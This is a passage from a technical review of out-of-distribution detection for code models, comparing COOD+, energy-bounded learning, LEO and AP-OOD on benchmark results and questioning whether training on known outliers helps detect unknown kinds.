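Bui applied the energy loss to source code in 2021 and called the method energy-bounded learning. For code classification, Bui took 60,000 outliers from the roughly 750,000 C programs in Project CodeNet. The classifier trained on 70% of these outliers and 70% of the POJ104 programs, which came to about 42,000 outliers and 36,400 familiar programs. Outliers therefore made up more than half of the training data.

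The most detailed results are for TBCNN, a convolutional network that processes a program's syntax tree. FPR95, which in Bui's version counts false alarms on familiar programs, was 99.71% for MSP and 68.62% for the energy score of a normally trained network. After training with outliers, it was 0.00%. Two of the other three classifiers also reached 0.00%, and the weakest, a recurrent network called Bi-LSTM, reached 5.96%. Bui also tested networks that predict a Java method's name from its body, using a pool of 700,000 CodeNet programs as outliers. Their FPR95 was 5.34% to 14.89% after outlier training, compared with 60.23% to 73.58% for the energy score of normally trained networks.

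There are several reasons to doubt these figures. The margins in the preprint look swapped. Bui lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out, which puts the limit for familiar programs above the limit for outliers. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, both photographs in the example above would have a loss of zero, so training would do nothing to separate them. Liu and colleagues print the same two lists in their main text, but their appendix gives the best values the right way round. Bui probably copied a printing error, and the code may well have used sensible margins.

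The repeated numbers in Bui's results are harder to explain. ODIN, a version of MSP with a temperature, has an FPR95 of 74.58% in four places, across three kinds of network and two tasks. Its area under the precision–recall curve is 40.59% for four of the five method-naming networks, and MSP's FPR95 is 89.71% for three of those five. Different networks are unlikely to agree to two decimals this often, so some of these values are probably copying mistakes. The repeated values all belong to competing scores, so they make the size of the improvement over those scores less certain but don't directly affect the results for energy-bounded learning.

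Bui withdrew the preprint in May 2022 because of "some flaws in our experiments", but did not specify them. *Towards Robust Models of Code via Energy-Based Learning on Auxiliary Datasets* (Bui and Yu, 2022), a three-page version, was presented at a software engineering conference that October. It covers only TBCNN, compares the energy score only with MSP, and does not report the margins or any ODIN results. It also describes a new step in which a tool called NiCad removes possible clones (near-copies of other programs) before outliers are sampled. Yet the three FPR95 values are the same as in the preprint, at 99.71%, 68.62% and 0.00%. A new sample of outliers and a new training run should have changed at least the decimals of the first two, so the figures probably come from the original experiment. Energy-bounded learning may still work well on code, but Yan and colleagues provide a better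 test of it by comparing COOD+ with a method that uses the same loss.

### How COOD+ trains

COOD+ keeps COOD's shared GraphCodeBERT encoder but changes the contrastive loss and adds a small classifier. Each batch contains N = 64 pairs, with K outliers and N − K familiar pairs. As before, s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between comment i and function j.

For familiar functions, a margin loss replaces InfoNCE:

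L_ID = Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, m − s(i, i) + s(j, i)),

where i runs over the familiar pairs, j runs over all other pairs in the batch, and the margin m is 0.2. A function's similarity to its own comment must exceed its similarity to every other comment by at least 0.2. Suppose it is 0.6 for the function's own comment and 0.5 and 0.1 for two others. The comment at 0.5 is too close and adds 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1 to the sum, while the one at 0.1 adds nothing.

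For the K outliers, the loss puts a cap on similarity:

L_OOD = Σₖ (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, s(j, k) − m).

An outlier's function should have a similarity of at most 0.2 to every comment in the batch, including its own. This makes sense for a misaligned pair but is much stranger for a pair with a misused variable, because the comment still describes what the function is meant to do. The contrastive part of the loss is the sum of both terms divided by the batch size, L_CL = (L_ID + L_OOD)/N.

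The second part is a rejection classifier, a three-layer network that estimates the probability that a pair is familiar. Yan and colleagues took the idea from an exercise used to pre-train CodeBERT, in which a network learns to spot tokens that another network has replaced. Their classifier judges whole pairs instead. With v_t as the comment's vector and v_c as the function's, its input has four parts:

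(v_t, v_c, v_t − v_c, v_t + v_c).

Each of the input's four parts has 768 numbers, for a total of 3,072. The first layer could compute the difference and the sum from the two vectors, but supplying them may make it easier for the classifier to learn how the vectors relate.

The classifier trains with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. If pᵢ is the classifier's probability for pair i, and yᵢ is 1 for a familiar pair and 0 for an outlier, this is

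L_BC = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ].

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign and sums over only the familiar pairs. As printed, it would train the classifier to reject familiar pairs and ignore outliers. The results rule that out, so these are almost certainly printing errors.

Both parts train together, and the gradients from both reach the encoder. The joint loss is L = L_CL + λ · L_BC, and Yan and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 after trying a range of values. The printed formulas divide the contrastive loss by the batch size twice and the classifier's loss only once, so the classifier's term can be the larger one even at this weight. Take a pair with a misused variable whose similarity is 0.7, in a batch of 64, and suppose the classifier wrongly gives it a 90% probability of being familiar. If the code's similarity exceeds the cap only for its own comment, the pair adds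 0.5/64² ≈ 0.0001 to the contrastive loss. Through the classifier it adds 0.2 × 2.3/64 ≈ 0.007, about 60 times as much. If the code divides the losses as the formulas do, most of what COOD+ learns about bugs comes from the classifier.

### The combined score

COOD+ multiplies two numbers to get its ID score. One is the classifier's probability, P_BC. The other is the cosine similarity after a sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

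P_ID = σ(s) × P_BC.

The following three pairs, with invented similarities and probabilities, illustrate the calculation:

| Pair | Similarity s | σ(s) | P_BC | P_ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.668 | 0.95 | 0.635 |
| Misaligned | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.95 | 0.487 |
| Buggy | 0.69 | 0.666 | 0.10 | 0.067 |

The classifier accepts the misaligned pair, but low similarity reduces the pair's score. The buggy pair has almost normal similarity, but the classifier rejects it. A threshold of 0.55 would accept the normal pair and reject the other two.

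The classifier's probability influences the product more than similarity does. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and similarity can change the product by a factor of at most 2.7, or less than 1.5 if similarities stay between 0 and 1. The classifier's probability can fall close to zero, which brings the product close to zero too. Similarity therefore mainly affects the ranking of pairs to which the classifier gives nearly the same probability. If the classifier gave the normal pair a probability of only 0.70, that pair's score would be 0.468, below that of the misaligned pair.

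Yan and colleagues do not explain why they apply the sigmoid to the raw cosine. Multiplying the cosine by a constant first, as InfoNCE does when it divides by the temperature, would have given similarity more influence.

### How many outliers are "a few"?

Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the training pairs with each of the four kinds of outlier, so outliers make up 4% of the training data. They took the 1% figure from work by Tian and colleagues on finding polyps in colonoscopy images. A batch of 64 contains between two and three outliers on average, and often none of a particular kind.

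The "few" outlier samples number in the thousands, whichever version of CodeSearchNet Yan and colleagues used. They cite the version that Guo and colleagues filtered, which has 251,820 training pairs for Python and 164,923 for Java. One per cent is about 2,500 pairs for Python and 1,650 for Java, and the four kinds of outlier together come to roughly 10,000 and 6,600. These numbers are a tenth lower if Yan and colleagues set aside the validation data first. The unfiltered corpus of Husain and colleagues has 503,502 documented functions in Python and 542,991 in Java, which would mean about 5,000 outliers of each kind.

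This matters little for three of the four kinds, because a program generates the misaligned, shuffled-comment and buggy-code pairs from familiar ones. The out-domain pairs require a collection of real questions and answers, and Yan and colleagues used an existing one. Someone who wanted outliers from a company's private search logs would have to gather and label a few thousand themselves.

At one minute per pair, one person could check 10,000 sample pairs in about four working weeks. Yan and colleagues suggest such a check might be done but do not report doing one. It would have some use, since a comment can still be readable after a few of its words are shuffled.

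They also do not report how the results change with the number of outliers. One per cent of each kind is enough for the results below, but 0.1 per cent might have worked almost as well, or not at all.

### Results

Three competing methods were trained on the same number of outliers as COOD+. Energy-based outlier exposure (EOE) applies the loss of Liu and colleagues to a GraphCodeBERT classifier for the yes-or-no version of code search. CuBERT, a Transformer for detecting and repairing bugs, accepts only one text at a time, so Yan and colleagues appended each comment to its function and trained the model to classify the result. 2P-CuBERT adds an earlier phase of contrastive learning on synthetic bugs. Its results cover only Python because its bug generator does not support Java.

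The tables also include two reduced versions of COOD+, one with only the contrastive part and one with only the rejection classifier. AUROC is as follows, in percent, with Python before the slash and Java after it:

| Detector | Out-domain | Misaligned | Shuffled-comment | Buggy-code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOD+ | 98.80 / 99.29 | 99.53 / 99.56 | 98.02 / 97.05 | 97.90 / 91.11 | 98.64 / 96.75 |
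| EOE | 98.96 / 99.49 | 91.18 / 88.83 | 98.37 / 98.71 | 94.78 / 92.27 | 95.95 / 94.82 |
| CuBERT | 92.56 / 82.59 | 91.13 / 49.38 | 88.92 / 50.14 | 60.93 / 67.97 | 86.11 / 62.53 |
| 2P-CuBERT | 92.26 / – | 84.42 / – | 86.38 / – | 92.87 / – | 88.51 / – |
| Contrastive part only | 93.91 / 93.73 | 99.89 / 99.65 | 82.57 / 83.24 | 52.56 / 50.12 | 85.83 / 82.47 |
| Classifier only | 96.49 / 98.67 | 74.27 / 64.55 | 97.53 / 95.35 | 95.71 / 94.09 | 90.43 / 88.16 |

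FPR95 separates the detectors more clearly:

| Detector | Out-domain | Misaligned | Shuffled-comment | Buggy-code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOD+ | 4.30 / 2.79 | 0.40 / 0.81 | 6.52 / 9.43 | 5.96 / 20.88 | 4.09 / 8.48 |
| EOE | 3.26 / 1.59 | 50.03 / 62.12 | 4.07 / 3.58 | 24.69 / 25.51 | 20.02 / 23.22 |
| CuBERT | 14.46 / 62.23 | 17.33 / 95.25 | 21.74 / 94.93 | 77.73 / 94.82 | 27.38 / 86.80 |
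| 2P-CuBERT | 15.16 / – | 30.83 / – | 26.92 / – | 13.94 / – | 22.65 / – |
| Contrastive part only | 25.44 / 23.76 | 0.17 / 0.31 | 72.97 / 78.14 | 93.99 / 95.53 | 42.57 / 47.96 |
| Classifier only | 8.67 / 3.92 | 61.38 / 78.89 | 5.68 / 10.17 | 10.95 / 14.40 | 22.98 / 26.86 |

COOD+ has the best overall result in both languages. COOD could not handle two kinds of outlier, accepting 93.58% of buggy Python functions and 85.18% of pairs with shuffled comments, whereas COOD+ accepts about 6% of each. The share of Stack Overflow pairs accepted also falls, from 48.25% to 4.30%. All these outliers are of the same kinds as those in training, so this test is much easier than detecting a kind absent from training.

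Detection is still weakest for Java bugs, about one in five of which are missed. The Java training set is a third smaller and contains fewer examples of bugs, which may be part of the reason.

Results from the two bug detectors suggest that a few outliers may not be enough for every network. CuBERT was built to find bugs, but its AUROC on buggy Python code is only 60.93%. 2P-CuBERT, which has an extra training phase on synthetic bugs, reaches 92.87%. The extra phase changes the training method as well as the number of bugs, but a shortage of examples is a plausible reason for CuBERT's failure, as Yan and colleagues also suspect. They give the same reason for CuBERT's results on Java, where it performs at chance on misaligned pairs and shuffled comments. That explanation seems less convincing, because CuBERT detects both kinds tolerably well in Python, and a training set a third smaller should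 not remove the ability altogether. A faulty training run could also explain the Java results.

### Outliers or design?

Unlike COOD, COOD+ trains on outliers and has a new design. EOE helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because it trains on the same outliers with a loss from 2020. Overall AUROC on Python rises from 80.50% for COOD to 95.95% for EOE and 98.64% for COOD+, so EOE achieves about 85% of COOD+'s improvement over COOD. On Java, the corresponding values are 79.05%, 94.82% and 96.75%, and EOE achieves 89% of the improvement.

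COOD and EOE are quite different, so this is only a rough division. EOE is more closely comparable to the two unsupervised classifiers that also use the energy score. All three use GraphCodeBERT and treat code search as a yes-or-no question, though their training losses differ. The unsupervised classifiers have an overall AUROC of 65% and 66% on Python and 62% and 59% on Java. On buggy code in either language, they score about 50%, while EOE scores above 92%. An increase of around 30 points with so little else changed is strong evidence that the outliers cause most of the improvement.

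The new design matters more when an operator has to choose a threshold. Overall FPR95 on Python falls from 52.31% for COOD to 20.02% for EOE and 4.09% for COOD+. The step from EOE to COOD+ accounts for a third of the total improvement and reduces missed outliers from about one in five to one in 25. The proportions for Java are similar.

Most of this advantage comes from misaligned pairs, of which EOE accepts 50% in Python and 62% in Java. One likely cause is that EOE's training data is contradictory. A classifier that decides whether a comment belongs to a function must be trained on mismatched pairs as examples of "no". If the energy loss counts these pairs as familiar, it lowers their energy while raising that of the misaligned outliers, which are the same sort of pair. COOD+ avoids this conflict because both parts of its contrastive loss lower the similarity of mismatched pairs. However,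 COOD accepts slightly fewer misaligned pairs than COOD+ does, even though it trains without outliers.

Without the misaligned pairs, COOD+ is no longer clearly better than EOE. The average FPR95 over the other three kinds is 5.6% for COOD+ and 10.7% for EOE on Python, but 11.0% and 10.2% on Java. EOE does better on out-domain pairs and shuffled comments in both languages, and on buggy Java code it has the higher AUROC, though also the higher FPR95. Someone who needed only a detector for these three kinds could reasonably choose EOE, but it requires turning the encoder into a yes-or-no classifier, which loses much of the encoder's ability to search.

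### What each part of COOD+ detects

The contrastive part alone detects misaligned pairs almost perfectly but does barely better than chance on buggy code, with an AUROC of 52.56% on Python and 50.12% on Java. This is despite training on thousands of buggy functions with a loss that explicitly penalized high similarity for them. A detector therefore needs more than examples of small differences. Its training objective also has to let it use them, and the similarity between comment and function seems to be a poor signal for finding a misused variable.

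This version improves on COOD overall, by 5.3 points of AUROC on Python and 3.4 on Java. Yan and colleagues credit the margin-based loss, but this version was also trained on outliers and COOD was not, so the loss may not be responsible for the gain. Training with the same loss on familiar pairs alone would show whether it is.

The classifier alone shows the opposite pattern. It detects buggy code and shuffled comments well but accepts 61% of misaligned Python pairs and 79% of Java ones. Yan and colleagues call its overall performance acceptable, with an AUROC above 90% and an FPR95 below 25%. That is true for Python, but for Java the AUROC is 88.16% and the FPR95 is 26.86%.

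On buggy Java code, the classifier alone does better than the complete COOD+: it accepts 14.40% of the outliers, while COOD+ accepts 20.88%. The contrastive loss may interfere, because it moves a function's vector towards a comment that doesn't describe individual variables, and the classifier uses the same vector. In Python, the complete version does better, accepting 5.96% of buggy functions compared with 10.95% for the classifier alone. As far as they report, Yan and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference of this size between the languages might also be due to chance.

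COOD's failure on bugs has two likely causes, the averaging of token vectors and the training objective. The classifier's results suggest that the objective matters more. The classifier receives the same kind of averaged vectors and still reaches an AUROC of 95.71% on buggy Python code, so averaging does not prevent detection. When the encoder is trained to detect misused variables, the Transformer layers can apparently spread the signal over many tokens before the vectors are averaged.

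It is less clear why the two parts work so well together. The combined score could use similarity to catch misaligned pairs that the classifier misses. Joint training could also improve the classifier itself, because the contrastive loss moves the vectors of mismatched comments and functions apart and makes the mismatch easier to detect. The published comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it removes a part from training and scoring at the same time. Distinguishing them would require measuring the classifier's probability on its own in the jointly trained network.

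### Other encoders

Yan and colleagues also trained COOD+ with three other encoders. CodeBERT is the predecessor of GraphCodeBERT and lacks its data-flow graph. UniXcoder and ContraBERT are newer. The overall results, in percent, are:

| Encoder | Python AUROC | Python FPR95 | Java AUROC | Java FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.64 | 4.09 | 96.75 | 8.48 |
| CodeBERT | 98.59 | 4.20 | 95.42 | 10.27 |
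| UniXcoder | 97.83 | 5.91 | 95.49 | 10.63 |
| ContraBERT | 98.25 | 4.76 | 96.19 | 9.32 |

AUROC varies by less than 1.5 points across the four encoders in either language, so COOD+ works about equally well with any of them. The newer models bring no improvement. CodeBERT almost equals GraphCodeBERT on Python, which suggests that the data-flow graph contributes little there, even though a misused variable changes the data flow. The gap is somewhat larger on Java. Yan and colleagues expect their approach to work for large language models too, since these are also Transformers, but all four encoders are small by today's standards.

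## Do known outliers teach a detector to catch unknown ones?

COOD+ trains on four kinds of outlier and is tested on the same four. Bui's energy-bounded learning takes its training and test outliers from one sample of CodeNet programs. Neither result covers shifts that nobody has identified yet, and the argument for training on familiar code alone is about those shifts. For example, if a company's programmers begin to type their queries in Portuguese, the operator can't tell from either result whether the detector would give those queries low scores.

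Defenders of outlier training can reply that by learning to separate familiar pairs from a few kinds of unfamiliar ones, a detector may pick up what makes a pair familiar in general, such as how a comment's wording usually relates to the code. They can also argue that an operator can add each new kind of outlier to the training data when it appears.

### What a classifier can learn from outliers

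Some of this dispute can be settled on paper. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x among familiar data, k(x) its probability among the known outliers, and π the share of familiar samples in training. A classifier that trains with cross-entropy, as the rejection classifier in COOD+ does, would with unlimited data and capacity arrive at

P(familiar | x) = π p(x) / (π p(x) + (1 − π) k(x)).

A detector trained to separate familiar code from known outliers ranks inputs by the ratio p(x)/k(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x among familiar code and k(x) is its probability among the known outliers. The best possible ranking for detecting a new kind of outlier, with probabilities u(x), is by p(x)/u(x). More samples of the known outliers make the estimate of k more accurate but contain no information about u.

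This is a particular problem for outliers made by corrupting familiar samples. Suppose one familiar comment in 1,000 is a question. Swapping variables in the functions leaves their comments unchanged, so one in 1,000 of the outliers' comments is also a question. Because questions are equally common among familiar samples and outliers, the ideal classifier ignores them. It would accept a Stack Overflow question as long as the variables in the answer looked right.

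A very varied set of known outliers is more likely to help a detector catch unknown kinds, even if it contains none of them. In the extreme case, k(x) is about the same for every plausible input, so ranking by p(x)/k(x) becomes ranking by p(x), which many unsupervised detectors try to estimate.

Unsupervised detectors have the same problem, because the best ranking depends on u and they too are trained without information about u. No single detector can be best against every kind of outlier. However, real networks are not ideal classifiers, and a network trained on swapped variables might use features that also work for other outliers. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

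### How LEO works

*Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification* (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests LEO, a detector that looks for vulnerable functions whose type of weakness was absent from training. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a growing, community-made list of security weaknesses. LEO trains on functions labelled as vulnerable or safe but on no outliers, so it counts as an unsupervised detector. One of its competitors does train on outliers, which do not overlap with the test data.

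LEO first selects relevant statements, because most of a vulnerable function is ordinary code that safe functions also contain. For example, if a function copies user input into an array that may be too small, the weakness may involve only the line that declares the array and the line that copies the input. A selection network gives each statement a probability of being relevant and keeps or drops it accordingly. This choice has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax.

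Mutual information guides the selection. It measures how much the selected statements X̃ reduce the uncertainty about the label Y (vulnerable or safe). Nobody can compute it directly here, so LEO maximises a lower bound,

I(X̃, Y) ≥ E[log q(Y | X̃)] + constant,

where q is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label. In practice, the selection network and the classifier train together to predict the label from the selected statements alone.

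With this joint training, the selection network could keep the first statement of every vulnerable function and the last statement of every safe one, and the classifier could then predict the label from the statement's position without using the code. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues also train the classifier on random selections that keep each statement with a probability of 50%.

The next step deals with the variety among vulnerable functions. One function may copy data without checking its size, while another checks an array index against the maximum but not the minimum. Both are buffer errors, but the code that causes them looks different. In each batch, LEO therefore sorts the vulnerable functions into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors. It then applies contrastive learning to the clusters:

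L = −Σᵢ (1/|C(i)|) Σ_c log [ exp(s(i, c)/τ) / Σₐ exp(s(i, a)/τ) ].

Here i runs over the vulnerable functions in the batch, C(i) contains the other functions in the same cluster as i, c runs over C(i), and a runs over everything in the batch except i. As before, s is cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. The loss falls when functions in the same cluster become more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch.

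After training, LEO clusters all the training functions. A new function's outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from its selected statements to the nearest cluster, and each cluster has its own covariance matrix.

Because the score uses only the selected statements, LEO is better suited to finding new types of weakness than to finding unfamiliar code in general. A function in a very unusual style could get a normal score if its few selected statements looked familiar.

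### Results on vulnerable code

The functions come from DiverseVul, a collection of 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 safe C and C++ functions in 150 CWE categories. Nguyen and colleagues train each detector on one, two or three categories and test it on vulnerable functions from another category. The baselines include a classifier scored by maximum softmax probability, Outlier Exposure, and SSD, which combines contrastive learning with the Mahalanobis distance and uses no outliers. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, which is again the share of outliers accepted, both in percent.

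| Familiar weakness | Weakness in outliers | Softmax | Outlier Exposure | SSD | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper authentication | Use after free | 67.93 / 86.30 | 68.93 / 79.30 | 66.71 / 84.78 | 76.75 / 69.71 |
| Privilege management | Information exposure | 69.28 / 79.36 | 70.05 / 80.30 | 72.70 / 79.92 | 79.33 / 76.89 |
| Incorrect authorization | Improper authentication | 80.28 / 50.00 | 79.29 / 71.21 | 82.55 / 46.97 | 87.06 / 33.33 |
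| Code injection | Input validation | 75.60 / 73.26 | 75.83 / 74.44 | 70.40 / 85.70 | 84.37 / 51.70 |
| Integer overflow | Memory-buffer bounds | 69.97 / 85.54 | 69.93 / 82.69 | 74.46 / 77.87 | 77.59 / 68.85 |
| Privilege management | Input validation | 71.90 / 72.96 | 73.29 / 77.33 | 69.69 / 85.33 | 79.51 / 64.30 |
| Incorrect and missing authorization | Improper authentication | 80.00 / 54.55 | 80.68 / 57.58 | 89.22 / 48.48 | 90.48 / 37.88 |
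| Privilege management, code injection | Input validation | 73.10 / 81.48 | 75.52 / 75.41 | 75.99 / 71.70 | 82.44 / 63.26 |
| Incorrect authorization, improper authentication | Input validation | 73.22 / 80.44 | 72.59 / 80.07 | 80.70 / 70.30 | 88.76 / 47.85 |
| Improper authentication, missing authorization, code injection | Use after free | 67.47 / 84.02 | 66.34 / 87.82 | 74.95 / 71.08 | 84.98 / 55.71 |
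| Average | | 72.9 / 74.8 | 73.2 / 76.6 | 75.7 / 72.2 | 83.1 / 56.9 |

LEO beats Outlier Exposure in every row, by an average of 10 points of AUROC. LEO also differs in its selection of statements, its contrastive loss and its score, so this gap does not show that outliers are useless. LEO's design clearly matters a lot, because when Nguyen and colleagues removed the clusters and the random selections, its average AUROC on six of the ten rows fell from 84.1% to 70.6%, slightly below the softmax classifier's 72.3%.

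The softmax classifier is a fairer comparison for Outlier Exposure because both turn statements into vectors the same way, so the main difference should be the training on outliers. That training raises AUROC by an average of 0.4 points, with changes ranging from −1.1 to +2.4, and worsens FPR95 in six of the ten rows. In this experiment, training on known outliers barely helped detect unknown ones.

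The result is weaker than it looks, mainly because it depends so much on which outliers the detector trained on. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as an auxiliary dataset disjoint from the test data, but don't give its source or size. If these programs were completely different from the familiar functions, separating the two may have been too easy to teach the network anything about subtle differences.

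Some of the tests are also very small. When the outliers are functions with improper authentication, the error rates of all four detectors are multiples of 1/66, so there were probably only 66 such functions. Outlier Exposure's largest loss, from 50.00% to 71.21%, would then be a difference of 14 functions. Without this row, its average FPR95 is almost the same as the softmax classifier's. Nguyen and colleagues report averaging over several runs, but averages would rarely all be multiples of 1/66, so these rows may come from single runs.

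The familiar data contain both vulnerable and safe functions, but the outliers in these tests are all vulnerable. If the familiar test functions included safe ones, a detector could get part of its score by recognising vulnerable code of any type, and LEO's labels and loss would help LEO do this. Even with this possible advantage, LEO accepts more than half of the outliers as familiar on average.

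### When outliers make detection worse

Training on one kind of outlier can also harm the detection of others. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this by comparing detectors trained with and without a single class of outliers. Their main examples are Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place familiar samples close together, and Deep SAD, a version that also moves known outliers away. For each remaining class of outliers, they compared recall, the share of outliers caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

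Training with pictures of tops as the familiar class and shirts as the outliers raised recall on pullovers, which resemble shirts. Recall on classes that do not resemble shirts, such as boots, stayed about the same or fell substantially. The effect was larger in data about the misuse of radio frequencies. Training on one type of misuse raised recall on that type and a close relative from almost 0 to above 93%, but recall on two other types fell by more than 50%.

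The damage was much smaller when the training outliers differed clearly from the familiar class. Training on sneakers raised recall to at least 80% for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and hardly changed it for the other classes. Training on a mixture of shirts and sneakers raised recall for most classes but lowered it for trousers, whatever the proportions. Ye and colleagues found similar patterns across six detectors and three datasets. They attribute these patterns to outliers close to the familiar data, which change the scores more, and unevenly.

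Recall on an unseen kind can fall even if its own scores stay the same, because the threshold depends on the familiar scores. For scores that follow bell curves, Ye and colleagues derive a formula that amounts to

recall = 1 − Φ((σ₀ Φ⁻¹(q) + μ₀ − μₐ)/σₐ).

In this formula, a higher score means less familiar code, and q is the share of familiar samples accepted. The familiar samples' scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the unseen outliers' scores have mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ₀ = 0, μₐ = 2, σ₀ = σₐ = 1 and q = 95%, recall is 64%. If training on other outliers raises σ₀ to 1.5, the threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.47 and recall falls to 32%.

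These findings are worrying for COOD+ because two of its four kinds of outlier are very close to familiar data. A function with one wrong variable, or a comment with a few words out of order, is much more like a shirt among tops than a sneaker among tops. COOD cannot detect these outliers well, so COOD+ needs to train on them, but outliers of this sort did the most damage in these experiments. Mixing all four kinds may reduce the damage without removing it, as happened with the trousers. The findings may not carry over to COOD+, though, because they come from small pictures, satellite data and radio signals, and COOD+ has a similarity score as well as its classifier.

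*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar problem with a classifier trained by binary cross-entropy, the loss that COOD+ uses for its rejection classifier. The task used coloured digits, with red digits and the digit one counted as normal. The classifier reached an AUROC of 98% when trained with a general auxiliary set of outliers. It reached 75% on the full range of anomalies when trained with only a subset of the task's real anomalies, which included blue digits, so variety was more useful here than genuine examples.

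### Broad collections and synthetic outliers

Most of the results in favour of outlier training come from broad collections of outliers, such as the web images Liu and colleagues used. The four kinds of outliers in COOD+ are narrow by comparison.

*AP-OOD* provides newer evidence for text. With outliers in training, it treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is familiar, where d² is the squared distance between the text's pooled values and those of the training data. Training then lowers this distance for familiar texts and raises it for outliers. One experiment uses the encoder of an English-to-French translation model and 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of text from websites. The detector then meets eight other collections:

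| Test collection | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with outliers | FPR95 without outliers | FPR95 with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 95.61 | 97.41 | 21.85 | 16.89 |
| Koran | 78.49 | 97.98 | 91.07 | 11.63 |
| Law | 63.23 | 60.30 | 89.19 | 95.91 |
| Medical | 80.16 | 81.28 | 61.55 | 79.79 |
| Subtitles | 87.39 | 95.41 | 66.35 | 29.25 |
| News discussions, development set | 67.64 | 92.32 | 87.85 | 49.03 |
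| News discussions, test set | 69.50 | 91.89 | 89.07 | 49.53 |
| News 2014 | 56.44 | 89.91 | 95.10 | 63.15 |
| Average | 74.81 | 88.31 | 75.25 | 49.40 |

This is good evidence that known outliers can help against unknown ones. The average AUROC rises by 13.5 points, and detection on the news collections goes from poor to fairly good. But the detector also accepts more legal and medical texts than before, which the average doesn't show. An operator mainly concerned about medical text would be better off training without the outliers.

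The legal texts also illustrate the ratio p(x)/k(x). A competing method, relative Mahalanobis, compares a text's distance from the familiar data with its distance from the outliers. Its AUROC on law is 30.11%, so it usually ranks legal texts as more familiar than texts from the familiar data. That could happen if legal texts resemble ParaCrawl less than the model's training data does.

Training on a few outliers is sometimes enough for a detector to catch other kinds. For the model that summarises BBC articles, the training outliers come from C4, a large collection of web text. With just eight of them, AP-OOD and two of its three competitors detect Reddit posts and chat conversations almost perfectly. But these are easy cases, since AP-OOD already has an AUROC above 99.7% on both without training on outliers. Even its results without outlier training depend partly on outliers, because the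 researchers chose the detector's settings by testing them on a separate sample of outliers.

Synthetic outliers can also be varied. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) create them from ordinary photographs. For a picture of a panda, a language model that accepts images lists background elements such as bamboo and a railing. Guided by an energy score, an image generator gradually replaces the panda with these elements until the panda is gone but the picture otherwise looks much the same. Li and colleagues use these pictures and the familiar ones to adjust CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

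Li and colleagues test the result on real photographs from other collections and report an improvement over existing methods of 2.80 points in AUROC and 11.13 points in FPR95. This seems to conflict with the finding that outliers close to familiar data do the most damage. However, Ye and colleagues used a single class of outliers, while Li and colleagues start from photographs of many kinds of object. Li and colleagues also keep CLIP's image encoder fixed and train only a small added layer and the text vectors of about half of the labels that stand for unfamiliar content, which limits how much training can disturb the model. COOD+ instead retrains the whole encoder on outliers from a few simple procedures.

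### Adding each new kind as it appears

If outlier training transfers poorly to new kinds of outlier, an operator could still keep adding them to the list of known kinds. But the detector accepts these inputs, so someone has to find them by checking accepted queries at random. If one accepted query in 1,000 is of the new kind and a reviewer checks 500 a week, the reviewer finds one every two weeks on average. By comparison, COOD+ was trained on roughly 2,500 examples of each kind for Python.

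The reviewer would not have to collect them all this way. A few examples may be enough to find similar queries in the logs or to write a program that generates more. But the approach works only for shifts that last long enough for someone to find them, so it would always lag behind an attacker who changes methods every week. Until someone finds a shift, the search engine handles the shifted queries without a warning.

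Updating COOD+ also takes a lot of work, because its training changes the encoder that the search engine uses. After each update, the operator has to encode every stored function again and choose a new threshold. AP-OOD leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the detector, for 1,000 short steps, so adding new outliers takes much less work.

### The missing experiment

A direct test on the Yan benchmark would train COOD+ on three of the four kinds of outlier, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each kind. Yan and colleagues have the data and code for this test but do not report running it.

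Each result would need a lower and an upper reference point. For shuffled comments in Python, COOD has an AUROC of 72.82% without training on any outliers, and COOD+ has 98.02% after training on outliers of that kind. If COOD+ reached 90% without shuffled comments in training, it would close 68% of the gap. The comparison would also need a version of COOD+'s contrastive part trained only on familiar pairs, because COOD uses a different loss from COOD+. Otherwise, an improvement due to the loss could be mistaken for a benefit of the outliers.

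The four kinds would not be equally informative. Misaligned pairs are not really unseen, because the contrastive loss trains on mismatched comments and functions in every batch. Buggy code would be a very strict test. COOD is at chance on it, so any AUROC clearly above 50% would mean that something carries over from the other kinds. Stack Overflow pairs matter most to an operator. The other three kinds are made from familiar pairs, so an ideal classifier would learn nothing from them about the style of a Stack Overflow question.

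If COOD+ performed nearly as well as usual on kinds of outliers it had not trained on, the main objection to outlier training would be much weaker. The network would have learned something general from the outliers, and a few easily made corruptions would be worth adding to the training of almost any detector. If its results on those kinds were about the same as COOD's, outlier training would do no harm but would help only with the kinds used in training. An operator would then choose COOD+ to detect those kinds and expect it to do no better than COOD on the rest.

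Results below COOD's would confirm the bias that Ye and colleagues found. An operator could then run both COOD and COOD+ and reject an input if either gives it a low score. To keep at least 95% of familiar inputs, each detector's threshold would have to accept 97.5% of them, so each would catch somewhat fewer outliers than it does when used alone.

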